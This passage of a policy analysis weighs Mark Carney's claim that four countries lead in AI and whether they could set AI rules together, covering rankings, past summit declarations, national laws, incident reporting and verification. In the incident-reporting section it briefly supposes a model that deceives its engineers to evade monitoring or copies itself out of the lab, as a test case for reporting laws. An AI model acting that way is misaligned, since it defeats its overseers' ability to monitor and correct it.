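The United States and China are clearly the leaders. France and Canada are in a group of perhaps a dozen countries far behind them, and others in that group, such as Britain, South Korea and Germany, do better on several measures. Carney's list is easier to defend if he meant countries whose own companies build general-purpose AI models, but it still omits some of them.

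There is no agreed definition of leadership in AI, so a country's rank depends on what one measures. The fullest recent figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Most of them describe 2024 or 2025, so they are at least nine months older than Carney's remark. In the table, "not listed" means that Stanford HAI does not name the country among the leading places for that measure.

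| Measure | United States | China | Canada | France | Others ahead of Canada or France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 (1st) | 30 (2nd) | 1 (joint 4th) | 1 (joint 4th) | South Korea 5 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 (1st) | 449 (4th) | 337 (5th) | 322 (6th) | Germany 529, Britain 523 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 (1st) | 41 (2nd) | 5 (9th) | Not listed | Hong Kong 15, Australia 14, Britain 9, Germany 8, Switzerland 7, Singapore 6 |
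| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 (1st) | Not covered | 31,450 (5th) | 18,820 (6th) | India 50,460, Germany 48,520, Britain 34,370 |
| AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | 65 (8th) | Not covered | 76 (6th) | 27 (14th) | Switzerland and Singapore 110, Sweden 81, Finland and the Netherlands 78 |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.7 (4th) | 7.0 (3rd) | Not listed | 0.6 (10th) | South Korea 14.3, Luxembourg 12.3, Japan 4.3 and four more |

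### Models

Of these measures, the number of notable models is the closest to what people usually mean by leading in AI. France and Canada each had only one in 2025, while OpenAI alone released 19.

The count relies on a selective list that the research group Epoch AI keeps by hand. Epoch AI includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A country gets credit if the paper introducing the model has at least one author at an institution there, so two countries can get credit for the same model. "Notable" is also a lower bar than "frontier", because a model can qualify for a clever technique and still be far less capable than the best ones.

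Leaderboards come closer to measuring capability. On Arena, people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and the site turns their votes into scores. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The two were close. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

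American and Chinese models had repeatedly overtaken each other for the lead since early 2025, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which cites the Stanford survey. No French or Canadian model was in contention for first place. If leading in AI means building frontier AI in the strict sense, only the United States and China were leaders among Carney's four countries.

### Computing power

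Training and running large models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's supply at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but it breaks that total down by the company that designed the chips rather than the country where they are.

The survey compares countries by their number of data centres, with Canada fifth and France sixth. This gives Carney only limited support because the count ignores each site's size, computing capacity and use, a limitation noted in the survey. A modest building full of company email servers counts the same as a giant AI campus. The count also places China behind Germany and Britain, which is a poor guide to their power in AI.

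Venture investment in computing infrastructure is much more concentrated. In 2025, more than 80% of the world total was in the United States, according to 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

France and Canada are both trying to build more AI data centres. Sputnik reported that an investment summit in France in June 2026 attracted pledges of €93 billion, mainly for AI and data centres. Macron also announced €1.55 billion of public money for quantum technology and semiconductor research. In Canada, the head of the telecom company Bell said on 14 September that an AI data centre in Saskatchewan would grow to 1.2 gigawatts, with total investment of more than C$50 billion.

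The Saskatchewan site would equal about 4% of the roughly 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity that AI data centres had worldwide at the end of 2025. This is a lot for one site in a country of about 41 million people. But the world total will be much larger by the time Bell finishes, and investors do not always keep their pledges. Data centres in Saskatchewan or near Paris would also still depend on foreign suppliers, because Nvidia provides more than 60% of the world's AI computing power and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

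Canada has since turned to Europe for computing power. Its researchers and start-ups gained access to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to other machines that the EU helped fund, as Loupia (2026) reported on 1 November in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Even together, Europe and Canada have less computing capacity than the giant centres in the United States.

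### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China, according to Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*, a law firm's summary of the Stanford figures.

Measured by private investment, China would barely count as a leader either. The EU as a whole attracted more private AI investment than China, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025). Yet Chinese models, unlike European ones, nearly matched American models.

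Part of the explanation is that much Chinese money comes from the state. Oninvest cites Stanford's estimate that Chinese government funds have put about $184 billion into AI companies since 2000. Private investment figures therefore reflect how a country pays for AI as well as how much it spends. Chinese companies also get more from their money. 刘 reports that leading Chinese models cost customers about a quarter as much as similar American ones for the same amount of text.

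France's government has committed less to AI contracts than Germany's or Britain's. From 2013 to 2024 it committed $320 million, compared with $505 million in Germany and $1.6 billion in Britain, Stanford HAI found. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on contracts and grants over the same period. France may have spent more in other ways, since contracts are only one form of public support for AI.

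### Research and people

Canada does best on measures of AI talent. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical talent, identified 31,450 authors and inventors in Canada who had produced AI research, datasets or models. Per capita, Canada had more of them than the United States and nearly three times as many as France.

Zeki does not cover China, which would almost certainly rank above Canada and France in total numbers. A head count also gives a first-rate scientist the same weight as someone who contributed to a minor paper. Canada's advantage may be shrinking. Around 2020, many more of these people were moving to Canada than leaving it. By 2025 more were leaving than arriving, and among the 21 countries in the data only India was losing more. In France, arrivals and departures were about equal, while Britain was gaining.

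France does better in a count of researchers at NeurIPS, the largest of the main AI conferences. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a Japanese bank's newsletter, reproduces a chart from The Economist showing the countries where NeurIPS papers' first authors work. France and Canada are both in the top ten, along with Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Israel, Japan and Australia.

Canada is near the bottom of the ten places listed in the ranking of the 100 most cited papers, and France is absent. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country, which helps places that collaborate a lot. Citations also take years to build up. But the American and Chinese lead is far too large for these factors to explain.

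Patents are the least helpful measure. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents account for over half of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010. A country's patent count can reflect the practices of its patent office and businesses more than the quality of its inventions.

### Combined rankings

Some organisations combine such measures into a single score. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China released an index it compiles with Peking University. The index covers 46 countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026). The institute scores them on 41 indicators in five areas: basic support, resources and environment, research, industry and applications, and international cooperation.

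The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, which put China 20.5 points ahead of the third-placed country. 刘 does not name that country or give scores for France and Canada, but third place scored about 40, so neither France nor Canada can have scored more than that. This is about half the American score and two thirds of the Chinese one.

China was 17.95 points behind the United States, so the gap between second and third place was larger than the gap between first and second. A country in third place would still not be close to the leaders.

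A Chinese state institute has an interest in a high score for China, and its choice of indicators can affect the result. But other rankings also put the United States first and China second. One is the Global AI Index, which has Singapore third and Britain fourth, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*. In a Stanford ranking from November 2024, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates came next. France was sixth, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), and Canada ranked below South Korea, which was seventh.

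Other rankings can give a very different order. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, aims to rank countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building rather than by their AI capability. China came first with 96.0, followed by South Korea with 94.2. France was ninth with 88.8, a tenth of a point ahead of the United States, and Canada was twelfth with 87.3. Few people would conclude that France is ahead of the United States in AI, but rankings vary enough that a politician could probably find one that flatters their country.

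### What France and Canada have

France's strongest claim to AI leadership is Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models. In November 2025, Science|Business called it a competitive alternative to the American and Chinese leaders. Very few companies outside the United States and China are described that way. Mistral is still small compared with its rivals, with revenue of less than $500 million, according to Oninvest.

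Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that also trains its own models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. Having such a company is valuable to a country worried about losing access to American AI, even if its models are not the most capable.

Canada's older claim to leadership is its research. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the work that modern AI builds on. Hinton and Bengio helped develop deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from examples, when many of their colleagues thought it was a dead end. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

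But Canada did not turn most of that research into large companies of its own. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. Google bought their small company the next year. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada can fairly claim to have been a leader in 2012, but that is weak evidence that it is one in 2026.

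The Canadian government makes the stronger claim in *AI for All*, a national strategy that its department for innovation and science published in June 2026. As Sputnik quotes it in Chinese, the strategy concludes that Canada is truly a global leader on key indicators of long-term competitiveness. It cites Hinton, Bengio and Sutton, and says that Canada has one of the world's few companies building frontier models, presumably Cohere.

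Whether these four countries lead in AI depends on which indicators the government had in mind. The claim is reasonable for researchers per head, where Canada beats the United States. It is hard to defend for models, and Canada's recent loss of researchers is a bad sign for the long term. Carney's own remarks that month didn't suggest that Canada dominates AI. He warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

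### The countries Carney left out

South Korea has perhaps the best case for a place on the list. It produced five notable models in 2025, more than France, Canada and Britain combined, and four of them came from LG AI Research. It leads the world in AI patents per head. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so the American industry depends on South Korea in a way it does not on France or Canada. Its weak point is talent, since Zeki found fewer than 6,000 AI authors and inventors there.

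Britain equals France and Canada on notable models and beats both on data centres, highly cited papers and total AI talent. Its score for venture investment in AI rose by nearly 35 points in the latest Chinese index. Google DeepMind, one of the world's top laboratories, has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. The US government could probably control access to its models more easily than the British government could, which might be a reason to leave Britain off a list of countries with AI of their own.

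The others have more uneven records:

- Germany has more data centres and more AI talent than either France or Canada, but no notable model in the 2025 count.
- Japan is strong in patents, and 刘 puts it with Germany, Britain and South Korea in the group just behind the United States and China in AI for robots. France and Canada are not in that group.
- Israel has 52 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, nearly twice the French figure, but only about 5,200 in all.
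- The United Arab Emirates was ahead of France in Stanford's 2024 ranking, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi built a large model, Falcon-180B, in 2023. It has only about 3,100 AI authors and inventors, although more are arriving than leaving.
- Singapore comes third in the Global AI Index and almost first in talent per head, but with six million people it cannot match larger countries in total numbers.
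- India has more AI authors and inventors than any other country in Zeki's data except the United States, and a larger share of the world's AI papers than the United States has. It is less prominent in the most cited ones.

The companies that lead in AI models would have very few new chips without TSMC's factories in Taiwan, though Taiwan does not lead in models itself. An agreement on AI that ignored Taiwan would leave out the industry's most important manufacturer, but China would never accept Taiwan as a separate participant.

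### How people took the claim

On the day of the meeting, an X user mocked Carney's remark, saying that the list should be just the United States and China and that Carney had added Canada and France only because he was standing next to Macron. Mark (2026) reposted the comment the next day in *No one believes Canada and France are relevant at all in AI*, on an American financial blog.

Sputnik went further, reporting that the claim had caused considerable confusion in the United States and that many American internet users thought Canada and France were well behind the United States and China. It said one user had replied with a ranking of countries by computing power that put the United States first, China second, Canada eighth and France tenth, but it did not identify the user or the source of the ranking. A couple of posts are poor evidence of what Americans thought, and most Americans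 had probably never heard of the remark.

Sputnik also had reason to welcome the story, because it belongs to the Russian state and Russia was not on Carney's list. But it interviewed Li Ruiju, a scholar at Xi'an University in China, who made a more serious argument. She thought Carney had defined leadership in AI in a way that suited Canada. In her view, the Canadian government emphasized where basic research began and who had a voice in AI governance, and played down computing power, data, capital and large companies.

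Li also saw a diplomatic motive and a domestic one. By placing France beside the superpowers, Carney flattered Macron and linked their countries as middle powers, which have more influence over AI rules as a group than alone. At home, voters like to hear that their country is a world leader.

Li is right that the Canadian strategy leans heavily on famous researchers, but it is less clear that Carney was using the same definition at Saint-Pierre. In the reported quotations, his only criterion was being at the front. A list based on research and a voice in governance would also have to include Britain, whose researchers appear on the most cited papers more often than Canada's do. Li's diplomatic explanation accounts for France's inclusion much better, because Carney was standing beside the French president.

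Li offered no evidence that Carney chose the words for a Canadian audience, though her point about voters is plausible, and he had been promoting Canada's AI strategy to investors days earlier. Macron repeated the same list in October, which shows at least that the claim was useful to a politician who was not seeking Canadian votes.

### The best case for the list

Stanford's count of notable AI models for 2025 includes only two from Europe, one from France and one from Britain. France was therefore the only EU country in the count, and a defender of Carney could argue that if any EU country belongs among the leading AI nations, it is France.

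The defender could then point out that rankings measure the wrong thing. A country that wants a say in how the world handles advanced AI needs people who know how to build it, and it can have many data centres or patents without having those people. France and Canada each have a company that trains large general-purpose models and is not controlled by an American or Chinese owner. Their engineers know from experience what a safety test can find and what a rule would cost a developer. Canada also has Bengio, who now works mainly on making AI safe, and more AI researchers per head than the United States.

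This is a decent argument for including France and Canada in talks about AI, but it does not show that they are among the leaders, and it does not single out Carney's four countries. South Korea meets the same test, with more notable models than France and Canada combined, and the United Arab Emirates has tried to meet it. The argument supports Carney if he meant that these were four of the countries that build advanced AI, but not if he meant, as Macron later did, that they were the only ones.

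## Have the four countries agreed on AI before, and could they set rules together?

The United States, China, France and Canada had accepted the same text on AI at least four times before Carney called on them to cooperate. None of those texts was binding, and none contained a rule that a company could break. Setting rules together would be much harder, because the four governments have very different laws at home and no reliable way to check whether the others are keeping their promises. They could more easily agree to warn each other about serious incidents, although most would have to change their laws for that to work well.

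| Text | United States | China | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Yes (led it) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul summit texts, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Yes | Yes (led it) | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
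| Appointment of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the texts committed them to

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU backed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies to deal with them. But they accepted that approaches would differ with national circumstances, so a government could honour the declaration without changing any law.

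Governments came closest to a common rule at the AI Seoul Summit six months later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model would pose severe risks without precautions. Their examples included a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons and one that copies itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. They also planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models.

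China was not among the countries listed in the ministers' statement, the shorter leaders' declaration published by the UK Government (2024), or an annex on safety science.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. The text on the Canadian prime minister's website has one short paragraph on trust and safety, in which governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to widen access to AI, make it sustainable and start a UN dialogue on governing it. China signed this time, but the United States did not. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

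The United States came back for the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, where the declaration committed governments to almost nothing. In it, they "take note of" a series of voluntary initiatives and, on security, recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries had endorsed the declaration as of 21 February, and the Indian foreign ministry's list later reached 90.

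Even there, the United States and China wanted different things. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, urged countries to chart their own "national destiny" with the United States as their partner. Chen Jiachang, the head of the Chinese delegation, promoted global cooperation on governance and the benefits of open-source AI.

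*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the summits have grown in scale and participation. Over the same period, the summit texts became vaguer about dangerous models. The increase in participants may be part of the reason, but the change of US president probably mattered more.

The two UN resolutions of 2024 were also easy to support. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. The resolution included a pledge to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" (GZERO Media, 2024). That may be the strictest sentence in any of these texts, but nobody was responsible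 for deciding which systems it covered.

China led the second resolution, which asked the international community to share AI knowledge and technology with poorer countries. The United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors, Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. Both resolutions concentrated on civilian AI, according to Lederer (2024) in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. On the day of the vote, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but attacked its plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, saying such measures would divide the world's standards and rules.

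The scientific panel shows how little it can take to lose American support. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the resolution that set it up in August 2025, with 40 members and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) shows that this resolution also passed without a vote. The panel reviews evidence and publishes reports but cannot regulate anything.

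In February 2026, however, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China and America's European allies voted in favour, The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported, and Canada joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. A week later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the Trump administration seems to object to permanent UN bodies more than to voluntary declarations.

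### Four sets of rules at home

To set common rules, the four countries would have to start from laws that differ in what they cover and even in how they define safety.

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and federal safety testing of the biggest companies' models is voluntary. States have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar reporting duty from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign government therefore can't be sure how long these rules will last, and the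 president it would be negotiating with may want them removed.

China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures exempt research that the company does not offer to the public in China. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese authorities have much more power to stop a product than American authorities do, but they use the rules partly to control political speech. The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

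France comes under the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. The act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, so the French government isn't the main regulator even for Mistral. American and Chinese companies must follow the same rules if they put their models on the EU market.

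Canada has no general AI law. Justin Trudeau's government proposed one in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since 2023. Ordinary laws on privacy, consumer protection and crime apply to AI companies, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute does research but cannot order a company to withdraw a model. When Carney asked other countries to help ensure that AI was safe, Canada had fewer rules for frontier models than California did.

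Even the two most similar laws, California's and the EU's, set different thresholds. Both use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to its danger, while Chinese law has no such threshold. California's law begins at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

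### One incident, four sets of duties

Suppose thieves steal a copy of a developer's frontier model and use it to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and a patient dies. The developer's obligations would depend on which country it is in. The table assumes the model is large enough for the local rules to apply.

| Developer's home | Whom it must tell | How fast | Whether the information may go abroad |
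|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and a public safety authority if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The office may pass reports to state bodies and the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments. |
| China | The provincial cyberspace office, or a sector regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | Four hours for most operators, one hour for critical infrastructure | Companies need approval to give data to foreign law enforcement, and may not share undisclosed software flaws abroad except with the product's maker. |
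| France | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". A code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days. | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state |
| Canada | Nobody under AI law. The Privacy Commissioner, if the theft exposed personal data and could cause significant harm | As soon as feasible | The commissioner may share information with similar foreign regulators under a written arrangement. |

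China has the shortest deadlines because the theft and the attack would count as cybersecurity incidents. Its reporting measures of November 2025 cover any cybersecurity incident that is serious enough, whether or not it involves AI. In the EU, companies that follow the code of practice have two days to report the worst disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

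Most of these companies operate in several countries, so one incident could trigger several reports. A Toronto developer that sold its model in Paris would have to report an incident to the EU's AI Office but not to the Canadian government, which might then learn about it from EU officials or a newspaper.

The laws overlap even less when nobody gets hurt. Suppose a developer discovers that its model deceived its engineers to get around their monitoring. California requires a report if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's act defines a serious incident as one that leads to actual harm, although the code also covers a model that copies itself out of the company's computers. The Chinese measures deal with damage to networks and data, so they probably wouldn't apply, and Canada has no rule. Yet governments would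 benefit most from hearing about such cases early, since other developers may be training similar models.

The United States and China began to work on AI incidents without France and Canada. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on the Sunday that Carney spoke at Saint-Pierre. Six days later, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

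Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But by 17 November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No general federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to Washington, and California gives them up to 15 days to report when no life is in immediate danger. The White House could therefore have no information to send Beijing promptly unless companies volunteered it.

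### Why four countries might do better than many

A small group can move faster than the UN, which took about 21 months to get from deciding to create its scientific panel to the panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said AI was advancing faster than governments could adapt.

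The group would also cover the main AI developers. If the United States and China agreed on a precaution and enforced it, nearly every frontier developer would have to follow it, and agreement from a hundred other countries would add much less.

Both arguments apply equally well to a group of just the United States and China. Those two governments agreed on their incident channel in less than a week, without other countries taking part. A supporter of Carney's list could reply that two rivals often need others to propose wording that neither wants to accept from the other. France could also contribute the EU's experience of regulating these models, and Canada has some of the leading safety researchers. That is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is modest. At its own summit in 2025, France persuaded China to sign but failed to persuade the United States.

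The United States might also object that any joint rule would limit its sovereignty, as it did over the UN panel. In a group of four, each member could refuse any text it disliked, so none could be outvoted as the United States was at the UN, by 117 to 2. But a single refusal would block the text for all four.

### Why others would want to be included

Many governments would see a group of four as a club of the powerful. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was "too consequential to be shaped by a few", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). At the UN vote in February, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that gave developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China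 would find it awkward to support that position at the UN and then write rules with three rich Western countries.

This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. If the four governments agreed that their own companies must test models for dangerous abilities before release, they would be restricting themselves, and people elsewhere would be safer without giving anything up. The objection would be much stronger if the four decided which countries could buy the best models. Even a safety rule could restrict other countries if only the largest companies could afford the tests, so those countries would want to see the details.

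Leaving out countries that can build advanced AI is a more practical problem, because a developer that disliked the rules might move its work to Britain, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. Nuclear testing raised a similar problem in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere and invited all other countries to join. France and China, two of the four countries Carney named, refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

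The same treaty also supports the case for a small group setting rules first. After years of slower negotiations, three countries finished it within weeks of starting their final talks in Moscow, and more than a hundred others signed it. It ended atmospheric testing by the two largest nuclear powers, even though it could not stop the two that stayed out. The four governments could likewise begin alone and let other countries join on the same terms, but they would do better to invite South Korea and Britain early, while the terms were still negotiable.

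EU law limits what France can agree to on its own. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, as it does with the AI Act, its treaties prevent a member state from making a binding international agreement that could affect those rules. France could sign a political declaration, as it did at Bletchley and Seoul, but it probably could not agree with Trump, Xi and Carney on binding duties for frontier developers unless the EU were also a party. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on the subject, is a precedent. The European Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024, the same day as the United States, and Canada signed the following February.

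The simplest solution would be to include the EU, as Britain did at Bletchley. That would add a fifth participant, representing 27 countries, and make the process somewhat slower. If the four kept to non-binding promises, France could take part without the EU, but the result would be another text like those they already had. Brookings (2026), reporting from a conference in Geneva, concludes that effective governance of AI will need both bilateral and global cooperation. It might be sensible for a few governments to handle urgent warnings while a wider group works on standards, which each country would then put into its own law, as members of the FSB do.

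### How anyone would know

Governments can sign a declaration without trusting each other, because they lose little if another signatory ignores it. But if a rule slowed their own developers, the American and Chinese governments would each want proof that the other was obeying it. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each sees the other as the problem.

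Inspectors could find a large data centre from its buildings and electricity use, but they could not tell from outside whether its chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely separate approaches to checking this without exposing company secrets. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one approach failed, another might still detect a violation.

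Yonadav Shavit had set out one such method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In outline, it works like this:

1. Chips occasionally save a compact record of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random and run them again on a computer they trust.
4. If the results don't match the saved records, the developer has some explaining to do.

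Random checks can catch fraud even if inspectors rerun only a small part of a long log. If a developer falsifies 1% of its log, a single check has a 99% chance of missing the fraud, but the chance that 300 independent checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors would therefore catch the developer about 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips. A government could hide a data centre or buy smuggled chips, and those chips would not appear in the log. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies. Security services might reasonably worry that a rival's monitoring device would also be used to spy on them.

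One reply is to develop the tools together before anyone has to rely on them. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues compared research areas by how much cooperation might leak secrets or help a rival build dangerous systems. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols could suit cooperation. Developing the tools would take years, and frontier developers release new models every few months, so this approach does not help much with the models of 2026.

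Binding rules also lack political support. On 19 November Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

An agreement to share warnings would need much less verification. A government that received a false alarm could investigate it, and an attack on foreign hospitals would be hard to hide for long. A model's misbehavior inside a laboratory would still be easy to conceal, so the four governments would have to trust one another to report it. But a country gives up little by sending a warning that describes the danger without revealing how the model works, and it may get a warning in return when it needs one.

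To start, the four countries would need a common definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline and a staffed contact office in each capital. The United States would have to ensure that developers reported incidents to the federal government, and Canada would need a reporting law. France would have to go through the EU to share anything the AI Office had learned in confidence. China already has the fastest reporting rules of the four, but its government would have to allow incident reports about Chinese models to be shared abroad.

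## How did Washington respond?

The US government does not seem to have answered Carney. There is no known news report of a reply from the White House, the State Department, the US embassy in Ottawa or any named American official. Someone may have replied privately, or in a statement that reporters missed. But Trump and his officials talked about AI nearly every day in the week after 20 September, so they had plenty of chances to mention Carney's call.

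From September to November 2026, US officials repeatedly said they wanted fast AI development and no international rules, though they were willing to talk to China about accidents. Some of these statements came before Carney spoke, and in the later ones officials were mostly answering other people. The statements suggest what Washington might have told Carney, but none of them is a reply to him.

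Washington had little reason to break its silence. Carney had not invited Trump to a meeting or asked him for a decision. The Americans also did not need Canada to bring them together with Beijing, because they were already dealing with it directly. Bessent proposed his AI alert system to Chinese officials on the same Sunday that Carney spoke.

The closest thing to an American view of Canada's AI policy dates from earlier in 2026. In a policy briefing, the US embassy in Ottawa supported Canada's goal of "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under its own control, and asked for more partnership, according to Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership*. But the briefing also showed that the two countries differ on trust and safety, the subject of Carney's call.

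### Before the visit

On Sunday 13 September, a week before the Saint-Pierre meeting, Trump said he did not want to give up America's edge over China. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings that the technology was moving too fast with too little oversight.

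A day later Trump was much harsher, calling the recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). The same Monday, Carney told Bloomberg that the world needed a technology stability board.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, supported the president's view. Hallas (2026) reported on 16 September in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Coxon's post on X had started that month's argument about AI.

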